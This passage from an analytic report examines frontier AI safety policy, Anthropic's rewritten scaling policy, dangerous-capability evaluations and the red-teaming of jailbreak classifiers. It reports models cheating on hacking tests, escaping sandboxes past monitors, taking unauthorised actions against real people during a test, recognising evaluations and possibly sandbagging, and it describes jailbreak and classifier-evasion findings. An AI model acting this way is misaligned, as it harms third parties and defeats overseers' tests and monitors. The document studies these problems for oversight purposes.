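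Anthropic's promise to delay while it is in the lead is also limited, because each week of delay shrinks the lead and the obligation ends when the lead is gone. Anthropic has effectively promised to use its lead for safety, which is worth something if the lead is large. But it admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether the lead is large.

A different check applies if Anthropic finds that the industry's absolute risk is high but defends going ahead partly on marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what rivals already pose. Its Risk Report must then explain how its models and protections compare with competitors', how that comparison affected the decision, what benefits justify continuing, and what Anthropic has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report.

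This is a safeguard against casual use of the argument that somebody else would do it anyway. But Risk Reports appear every three to six months rather than with each release, so approval could come after a model is already in use. The company itself also judges how large a role the comparison played.

### Anthropic's verdict on its first policy

When Anthropic published version 3.0, it reviewed its goals for the original policy. It had hoped to put pressure on itself, encourage rivals to adopt similar policies, and build agreement about when models become dangerous. It had also hoped that governments would be ready to help by the time the required safeguards were beyond any single company.

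Anthropic judged that the internal pressure had worked, because the need to meet the ASL-3 standard pushed staff to build better filters against weapons questions at a reasonable burden to the company. This is believable, since blocking jailbreaks takes work from many teams with other priorities, and a public requirement gives them a shared deadline. But Anthropic rewrote the policy before it had to meet a requirement that was too burdensome, so nobody knows whether the pressure would have worked in that case.

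Anthropic also counted imitation as a success. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and some companies built filters against biological weapons. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says he encourages this by asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He finds that those companies then take more interest, and calls the idea a "Race to the Top". The timing of the other frameworks supports the claim of imitation, although governments were also pressing for them, and the Seoul commitments later made them an explicit promise. The practice that spread most widely was publishing a framework, which is much easier for a company than stopping work.

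Little agreement about risk emerged. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it was unsure about the model's risks, but that kind of uncertainty is a poor argument for making other companies do the same.

Government action also disappointed the company. It complained in February that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth and that safety had little traction at the federal level. Four months later the federal government forced it to withdraw two models, which was not the kind of coordination it had wanted. The highest safeguards remained out of reach in any case. Anthropic cites RAND's finding that the top level in RAND's security framework, designed to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

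Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining its future safety levels loosely enough to make compliance easy. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy, which it surely would have been.

### The dispute over the rewrite

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, worked with METR on the original idea for such policies in 2023. He argues that they were never meant to make one responsible company stop while others carried on. He also thinks that goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable, and that the old policy's future requirements were so far out of reach that staff could not plan sensibly to meet them.

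He also thinks the old rule distorted how Anthropic assessed risk. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to pause, so everyone had a strong reason to find that it had not. Karnofsky says he felt that pressure, though he does not believe it led the company to make unreasonable decisions.

Events since then offer some support for this. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the automated research threshold, a finding that would have had far heavier consequences for the company under the old policy. Yet the public version of its August Risk Report had made the speed-up look smaller than the private version did. Lighter consequences may make a company more candid about a finding, but they evidently do not remove every reason to present it favourably, and they also make the finding matter less.

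Karnofsky argued that if Anthropic paused alone, the pause would not work as a warning. With the evidence ambiguous, outsiders would think Anthropic was overreacting, and rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire. He did not expect any frontier company to slow down substantially because of a policy like this one.

OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is partial evidence against that expectation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's new precautions to a security incident involving Hugging Face and early evidence about Astra's hacking ability. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) intended for deployment, and it kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The new monitoring added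 about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A threshold written in advance thus helped to slow a leading developer without an agreement among its rivals. Karnofsky could fairly answer that two weeks is not substantial, and that one of OpenAI's models had just broken into another company's systems, which is a stronger motive for caution than a policy.

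Williams and Freund of GovAI initially disliked the rewrite but later accepted it, with reservations. In their view, Anthropic had three choices. It could keep its promise to pause and honor it, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks, which they prefer. Because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, they saw dropping the promise as a smaller loss than other critics did.

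Their list leaves out a commitment Anthropic could have made, to delay a dangerous model for a fixed number of weeks, long enough to repair safeguards and warn others but too short to lose its position. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes the company voluntarily doing something similar in November. Williams and Freund suggest other promises it could have kept, including minimum staffing for its safety goals and board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. They add that if only regulation can solve the collective action problem, Anthropic ought to be campaigning harder for regulation.

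Their main worry about the rest of the industry is that companies will copy the weaker promises without the extra openness. So far the evidence for this is thin. OpenAI adopted its competitor clause ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, so it could not have copied the clause from there. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August as its models approached the old thresholds, and it described the accompanying measures as tougher. But a company can tighten its monitoring while loosening its promises, so the text of the new framework will be better evidence than the announcement.

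The critics' complaint is about trust. Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises, but argues that people had relied on them and that breaking them makes later cooperation harder, both between companies and with governments. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, telling Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But competitors were always likely to do that, and a promise of restraint is not worth much to the people relying on it if it lasts only until restraint puts the company at a disadvantage.

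In Anthropic's defence, it did not break the policy as written, since the escape clause was there from the start and the company had always been free to revise the policy. Still, Williams and Freund think that Anthropic let people believe the promise was binding and failed to correct them, and Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for that impression. The old clause also allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards only if a rival was at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and only after Anthropic had made a serious effort to persuade the government to act. The critics are right that Anthropic gave up a central commitment, though Karnofsky may also be right that the company would have dropped it the first time it became expensive to keep.

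### Whether anything would still force Anthropic to stop

Version 3.4 comes closest to imposing a duty to stop with its promise to delay while Anthropic has a clear lead. The promise depends on two conditions. The first is arguably met, since Anthropic announced in November that it had reached the research threshold. The second requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. Anthropic is unlikely to have such evidence about companies that keep their strongest models private, and without it the promise does not apply.

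Anthropic commits to maintaining ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do, but Williams and Freund found it unclear whether the company would pause if it could not maintain them. The board and the trust could refuse to approve a Risk Report that relied heavily on marginal risk. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. Amodei has written that the company would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, which leaves the decision to the people building it.

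OpenAI's 2025 framework is blunter. If a model reaches Critical capability, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Because OpenAI writes that standard, it also controls when the halt ends.

Anthropic can remove even its conditional promises. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish the new version no later than the day it takes effect.

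## Testing what a model can do before release

Thresholds and promises to delay have no effect until someone knows what the model can do, and most of that knowledge comes from capability evaluations. By late 2026, these evaluations could still reveal dangerous abilities, but they had become much worse at ruling them out.

### From a threat to a score

An evaluation starts with a threat, such as a science graduate who wants to grow a dangerous virus. Testers cannot carry out the threat itself, so they build substitute tasks, such as questions about virology. They then try to get the model's best performance, score its answers and compare the score with a baseline, usually the performance of human experts or of people who have only the internet.

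The Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions that include images, is a typical case. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, human experts averaged 0.221 on the test and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. (Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable is the public version and has stricter safeguards on biology and hacking.) The model clearly beats the average expert on these questions, but its score is much weaker evidence of what a graduate could do with its help, because the graduate would also need equipment, practical skill and patience.

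A test score can easily understate a model's ability. Anthropic ran many of its biology tests on a version without safeguards, but even that version occasionally refused to answer. A tight limit on how much text a model can process also lowers scores. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's body for testing AI models, caps its shorter hacking tasks at 2.5 million tokens (words and word fragments). The cap makes models comparable over time, but the institute acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that it understates what they can do.

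Cheating can inflate a model's test scores. AISI tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models on hacking tasks, and all of them tried to get around the rules, in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Some searched the internet for solutions, and some attacked systems outside the test. Testers who count those runs as ordinary successes will misjudge the model, although breaking into a system outside the test does show some hacking skill.

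An AI model that grades another model's answers can also make mistakes. In November 2026, Anthropic warned that an AI judge may pass an answer containing harmful information because the answer also includes a safety warning, as Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

Easy tests can show that a model is safe. A model that fails basic virology questions is very unlikely to guide a novice through making a weapon, so the company can reasonably stop testing there. But passing proves little, because answering questions is a small part of making one. To show that a model is dangerous, testers have to compare people doing harm-relevant tasks with and without it, and find that those with it do substantially better. Such trials are slow and expensive, and companies could do without them while their models still failed the easy tests.

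### Why biology stayed ambiguous

That period had ended by February 2026, when Anthropic's models were passing most of the biology tests the company could run quickly. This left Anthropic in what it called a "zone of ambiguity" about the risk.

Harder automated tests have been inconclusive. On two long tasks about acquiring a pathogen, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. In another test, a model must design DNA fragments that would assemble into a virus and get past the screening that DNA suppliers use. Mythos 5.1 met all five marking criteria for only one of ten pathogens. But Anthropic doubts that the marking reflects whether a design would work biologically, and plans to drop the test.

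The obvious remedy is to test what people can do in a laboratory with a model's help. Anthropic has said that it supported an extensive trial of this kind, which it did not name, and that the results "remain ambiguous". The best-known trial, which the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025, fits that description well. According to a METR (2026) post, the group ran it because OpenAI's o3 had just beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but it was unclear whether a novice could turn such answers into laboratory work.

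Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic material. About half could use only the internet. The rest could also use the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 5.2% of the group with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

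AI did not help on the main measure, but Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the AI group did better on 16 of 17 other comparisons. A statistical model of how far people got through each task estimated an 81% to 96% probability of at least some benefit.

The percentages for the core tasks correspond to about four successes with AI and five without. With numbers that small, a 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from roughly 0.2 to 2.8. The trial is therefore compatible with AI making novices anywhere from much less likely to nearly three times as likely to complete the full set of tasks. It is decent evidence against a fivefold benefit. It is also reassuring about the models of mid-2025, since beginners using them mostly failed.

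The study's result is less reassuring about later models. Anthropic's main complaint about such studies is that stronger models are available by the time they finish, so a company deciding on a release in late 2026 would have careful evidence about the previous summer's models. It is also hard to estimate how much danger follows from success in the laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the study found a fivefold benefit.

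Novices may also be the wrong people to test, because somebody with scientific training needs less help and could do more harm. AI might therefore become dangerous in expert hands first. Anthropic does test its models with experts, but only in planning exercises. For Mythos 5.1, it paired five PhD-level biologists with specialists in using AI and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the teams included experts on plant disease. The graders could not reliably tell those teams' plans from the others, and the best team of generalists beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, but all the teams had the model, so there was no control group to test that opinion against.

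The exercises for Mythos 5.2 two months later gave similar results, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, a slightly earlier model. But no report has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Someone then has to turn these results into a decision. Anthropic wasn't sure whether Mythos 5.1 had passed its threshold for known weapons but treated it as if it had, and judged that it fell short of the threshold for novel weapons. Mowshowitz agrees with the same judgement on novel weapons for Mythos 5.2, but wants to know what higher number would have changed it. The question is fair, because even with a pass mark for each automatic test, someone must decide how to combine the tests with expert opinion, and experts can disagree widely. Two chemistry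 experts rated Mythos 5.1's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it 0 out of 4.

### Ten attempts on a simulated network

Hacking is easier to test realistically, because testers can build the target. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for a model to attack. The Decoder reports that AISI's range "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines in four sections, and that a full attack takes 32 steps. The model starts without any passwords and has to find weaknesses, steal login details and move from machine to machine until it reaches a protected database. AISI estimates this would take a human expert 20 hours.

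Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, as AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. The Decoder later reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts.

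A score of 3 against 2 in ten attempts each is no reason to think that Mythos Preview was better at hacking, because ten attempts are very few. A model with a true success rate of 25% would succeed exactly twice in 28% of batches of ten and exactly three times in 25% of them.

In May, AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and updated its figure for GPT-5.5 to 3 of 10. The last column below shows the exact binomial 95% confidence interval for the true success rate.

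| Model | Completed attempts | Plausible true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, as first reported | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| GPT-5.5, in May | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

Even the rise from 3 to 6 could be luck. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, gives a p-value of 0.37, and researchers usually want less than 0.05 before they call a difference real. A real improvement is more likely given that the later version also completed AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, while the first version had got stuck partway. To measure a success rate of around 30% to within ten percentage points, AISI would need about 80 attempts, each of which can use up to 100 million tokens.

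A company can recognise a danger before release without knowing a model's exact success rate. One complete success proves that the model can carry out an attack, and a real attacker can try again. At a 25% success rate, five independent attempts give a 76% chance of at least one success. Failures are harder to interpret, because a model that fails ten attempts out of ten could still have a true success rate of up to 31%.

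The range is also easier than most real targets, because it has no active defenders and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended business networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say how it would perform against well-defended ones.

AISI's shorter hacking tasks are becoming too easy to measure the most capable models. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend, and Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. Without the token cap, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a limit on task length. It is now building cyber ranges with active defences.

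Company tests often have far larger samples. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the models may have seen some published flaws during training, and finding a flaw is only one part of an attack.

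### Tests of automated AI research

Testers can give a model research tasks and see how many it solves. Mowshowitz quotes METR's findings on an early version of Mythos 5.2, which METR considered a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. The model solved a clear majority of an internal set of research tasks that represent about a month of unpublished academic work. METR still thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research at Anthropic, but was not certain.

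Checkable tasks leave out much of what a researcher does, such as choosing what to study and noticing that a result makes no sense. Anthropic therefore also measures the pace of its own progress, which is what it is worried about. For Mythos 5.2, it estimated a speed-up of 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. In 32 of 100 refits of the trend, the speed-up reached 2, the level in Anthropic's threshold.

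Anthropic concluded that using the model internally did not double its rate of progress. Mowshowitz rightly objects that nobody can rule out a doubling from those numbers. The estimate suggests that the speed-up was probably less than twofold, but that would not have been enough under the stricter rule Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4. The conclusion therefore depends as much on how Anthropic chooses to treat uncertainty as on the measurement.

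### Alignment tests and models that notice them

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, while an alignment test measures what it tends to do when nobody has told it to misbehave. Mythos 5.2 has undergone both kinds of test for escaping from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment.

To test what Mythos 5.2 tends to do, Anthropic gave it more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which it could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that it used login details or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. AISI tested capability instead, by having models try to escape past a monitor that checked their actions. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, reports that 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts in the weakest sandbox succeeded without an alert, compared with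 less than 15% for earlier models. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards off and excluded the 64% of runs in which the model refused.

These results suggest that the model is fairly capable of escaping but rarely tries to. The claim that it rarely tries assumes that it behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere. There is reason to doubt this, because the same AISI report, from December 2026, found that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation.

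A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and it can believe it and still behave as usual. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a figure from Anthropic's system card that better reflects whether the belief affects behavior. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to examine transcripts from its automated alignment audit. In 43% of them, the internal evidence indicated that Mythos 5.2 was treating the situation as a test and that this was affecting a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%.

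OpenAI also says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) explains that such a model may give the answers evaluators expect, which makes good results harder to interpret. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in only 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios from the start-up Gray Swan, the lowest rate of any model. The model may rarely cheat in general, or it may have recognised the tests and behaved differently during them.

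Some invented numbers illustrate how much this could matter. Suppose a trustworthy model passes an alignment test 99% of the time, and an untrustworthy one that does not notice the test passes 20% of the time. A pass is then about 5 times as likely to come from the trustworthy model, and a failure is 80 times as likely to come from the untrustworthy one.

Now suppose that the untrustworthy model recognises the test in half of its runs and passes all of those. Its pass rate rises to about 60%. A pass now favours the trustworthy model by only 1.7 to 1, but a failure still favours the untrustworthy one by 40 to 1. If it recognises the test 96% of the time, a pass is almost no evidence either way, while a failure still favours the untrustworthy model by about 3 to 1. The 96% reported for Mythos 5.2 measures only how often it considered that it might be in a test, so this last case is much worse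 than anything AISI has shown.

A model's awareness that it is being tested therefore weakens the evidence for releasing it much more than the evidence against. An incident at AISI in July 2026 is a reason to take bad test results seriously. AISI had given Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network but left the internet connected. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run, it tried to attack outsiders through the software they relied on.

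Thinking that everything was part of the exercise may not excuse the model's behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation for AISI and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

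Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models were aware of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). To settle this, a developer would have to measure how much the same model's behaviour changes when it believes it is being tested. cheema's main criticism of the Mythos 5.2 system card is that it offers little or no estimate of this effect in either direction. The criticism seems right, because how often a model is aware of a test matters far less than how much that awareness changes its behaviour.

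Capability evaluations can also mislead, because a model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report raised this possibility and warned that models may notice tests more often than its researchers can detect. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored Mythos 5.1. Success on a cyber range is still good evidence of ability, since a model that lacks the skill could succeed only by cheating.

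Testers have often looked for such behaviour in the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers, but this reasoning is becoming less informative. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for AISI, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. For example, 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing it down can also notice that it is being tested without revealing this in its written reasoning.

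Developers have responded by making tests more realistic and by gathering evidence outside them. OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use, and has AI agents search for misbehaviour. Anthropic does much the same and also studies its models' internal activity. During internal use, it found Mythos 5.1 getting round safety filters or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Evidence from real work is valuable because the model sees fewer signs that it is being tested, but a company can collect it only once the model is in use.

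## Red-teaming the safeguards

If capability evaluations show that a model could help with a serious attack, the case for releasing it depends on how well its safeguards withstand red-teaming. A long run of failed attacks is much harder to interpret than a single success, which proves that a safeguard has a flaw. Yet Anthropic relied largely on such failed attacks when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026.

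### Layers that fail differently

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the protections around a family of models that the company made generally available on July 9, 2026. There are four main layers:

1. **Refusal training.** OpenAI trains the model to turn down prohibited requests, including disguised ones.
2. **Real-time classifiers.** A fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches on hacking, biology or chemistry. If it does, a slower model compares the answer with OpenAI's rules and can block it. On the two larger models, Sol and Terra, other classifiers read the model's internal activity as it writes and can pause the answer during a check.
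3. **Account monitoring.** Automated systems, and sometimes people, review accounts that repeatedly cause concern. OpenAI can restrict or ban them.
4. **Access checks.** Security researchers and biologists who prove who they are can get some help that the public cannot.

With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic from its most capable models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, because some attacks are spread over many requests and can be detected only by looking back over them. Anthropic says it does not train models on this data.

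Each layer of safeguards misses some harmful requests. On OpenAI's hardest test cases, a model with refusal training alone responded safely to 94.3% of severe biology prompts, a slightly lower rate than the previous model's. The real-time system caught 94.8% of the biology cases but only 80.6% of the hacking cases. OpenAI chose difficult examples, so the miss rate in ordinary use should be lower.

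Two safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss only 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 10% if they miss the same attacks. OpenAI therefore trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers, so that one trick is less likely to defeat both.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, measured how much each safeguard protected an older Claude model. Most of the protection came from separate classifiers rather than the model's training. When they replayed a sample of red-teamers' attacks, about 16% succeeded against a version without safeguards. That figure is low probably because many attackers had reworded their questions until the answers were harmless. Refusal training reduced the success rate only to 14%. Adding a classifier on the user's requests reduced it to 2%, and adding a second on the model's answers reduced it to 0.5%.

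### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak, unlike a universal one, works only in specific cases, such as for one kind of question. The difference matters because serious attacks take many steps. OpenAI estimates that a hacker would need dozens to hundreds of exchanges with a model to get meaningful help.

Based on their most successful red-teamer, Sharma and colleagues assumed that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If an attack has ten steps and the outcomes are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. With a universal jailbreak, the outcomes are no longer independent, because the method that worked at the first step also works at the other nine.

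A narrow jailbreak usually goes on a list of things to fix, but a universal one is more serious because it undermines the claim that the public cannot use the model's dangerous abilities, and the decision to release depends on that claim.

However, companies set different thresholds for how broadly a jailbreak must work. For Fable 5, Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks most or all hacking tasks. When OpenAI first checks its outside testers' findings, it looks only at whether an attack works on "multiple examples", though longer tests follow. Someone can also get past a classifier without getting anything dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company blocks many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. It calls a method that unblocks only these requests a minor jailbreak, and puts the finding that led to Fable 5's withdrawal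 in that category.

Without an agreed definition of a jailbreak, a developer and an outsider can sincerely disagree about whether one has occurred. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with a prompt, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's current classifiers grew out of work by Sharma and colleagues. They are based on a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the model may and may not discuss. It allows explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A model without safeguards writes many examples of both kinds, software varies their language and style, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on the results. When a new danger appears, staff can change the list and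 train the classifiers again.

The first study, from January 2025, tested a prototype of a system that Anthropic has since replaced. The company invited 405 people to attack the prototype, and about 183 took an active part. To earn a reward of up to $15,000, they had to use a single method to get answers to ten questions about weapons of mass destruction. The researchers' headline figure was more than 3,000 hours of work, and their central estimate was 4,720 hours. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

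This was impressive, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat website, so the company could not have sold it. The researchers then built a practical version to block help with chemical weapons. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and raised running costs by 23.7%. The red-teamers never attacked this version, so the study's best evidence of strength comes from the unusable prototype.

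The red-teamers also found weaknesses outside the classifiers. They got many of their best scores by exploiting the grading software with long answers or harmless versions of the questions. One apparent universal jailbreak relied on a software error that let the model generate up to 128 more tokens after a classifier had triggered a stop. A company has to red-team the whole product because attackers can exploit a flaw in any part of it.

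The clean result of 2025 did not last. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that people who kept attacking a later version of the same design found four universal jailbreaks, after an average of 27 hours each.

The researchers' main repair was to have one classifier read each answer together with the question, since an answer can look harmless on its own. This was stronger but cost 50% more to run. To save money, they added a probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity that costs almost nothing. The probe checks all traffic first and sends about 5.5% of it to the full classifier. The probe and the classifier also tend to make different mistakes, so they work better together than two ordinary classifiers do.

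Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as high-risk if it got adequate answers to more than five of eight weapons questions.

| System | High-risk attacks found | Red-teaming attempts | Computing cost, older design = 100 | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer read together | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one second | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
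| Probe first, then classifier and probe combined | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

In about 1,736 hours of attacks on the last system, nobody found a universal jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions. The clearest gain is the lower cost. The gain in strength is less certain, because at the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced only three or four high-risk attacks on average, and chance alone would have produced one or none about 12% of the time.

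The researchers also admit in a footnote that experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table. These experts needed automated tools and a lot of effort. A reward programme mostly measures what its participants will do for the money on offer, and a real attacker with a strong motive might use the same tools and work as hard as these experts did.

### Testing Fable 5 before its launch

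Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a similar two-stage system for hacking requests. When the classifiers detect a dangerous topic, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. To test the system, Anthropic wrote realistic hacking tasks that its earlier models could usually complete, so that a failure would show that the safeguards had worked rather than that the task was too hard.

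Anthropic described the following tests in the system card:

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reward programme | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two narrow jailbreaks, on simpler tasks |
| Private reward programme | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of short tasks completed |
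| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | At least ten days | Several narrow jailbreaks, one of which exploited a flaw in Firefox |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No jailbreaks |
| UK AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | Just over two days by launch | Partial success, with testing unfinished |

The automated attacker was a version of Claude without safeguards that could go back and try again whenever Fable 5 blocked it. It had completed 57% of the same tasks against Opus 4.8, so the new safeguards made a large difference. Another outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single requests, and none worked.

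UK AISI got further than most other testers. Within a few hours, it had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. About two days later, its testers could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to finish a long one. They were still working on this when Anthropic launched the model.

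Three days after the launch, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and the company's own teams had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. The launch announcement had been worded more carefully, saying that outside organisations had found none "on long-form agentic tasks so far" and that UK AISI had made progress towards one.

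The evidence supports the claim that Fable 5 was much harder to jailbreak than earlier Claude models, but it is weaker on how long the safeguards would hold. Participants in the largest test attacked a different model with similar protections, and they could not automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic had expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. UK AISI partly succeeded sooner than that, and the most promising attack was unfinished when Anthropic decided to release the model.

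An outside group also tried automated attacks in June, covering 7,826 harmful goals. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 resisted most of the attacks but were more vulnerable than overall averages suggested.

Anthropic suspects that no company can currently make safeguards perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and it expects someone to find universal jailbreaks eventually. It aims to make them so slow and expensive to develop that it can catch an attacker before they use one on a large scale. According to the company, nobody had found one for Fable 5 by June 30.

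The extra caution inconvenienced ordinary users. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, who complained that the model refused even to read a blog post with some connection to hacking. Etay Maor of the security firm Cato Networks called the safeguards "speed bumps rather than barricades", because the dangerous ability is still in the model. Anthropic's description of its own aim is similar.

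### GPT-5.6 and the jailbreaks found in every round

OpenAI put more of its effort into automated attacks. It used over 700,000 A100-class GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6.

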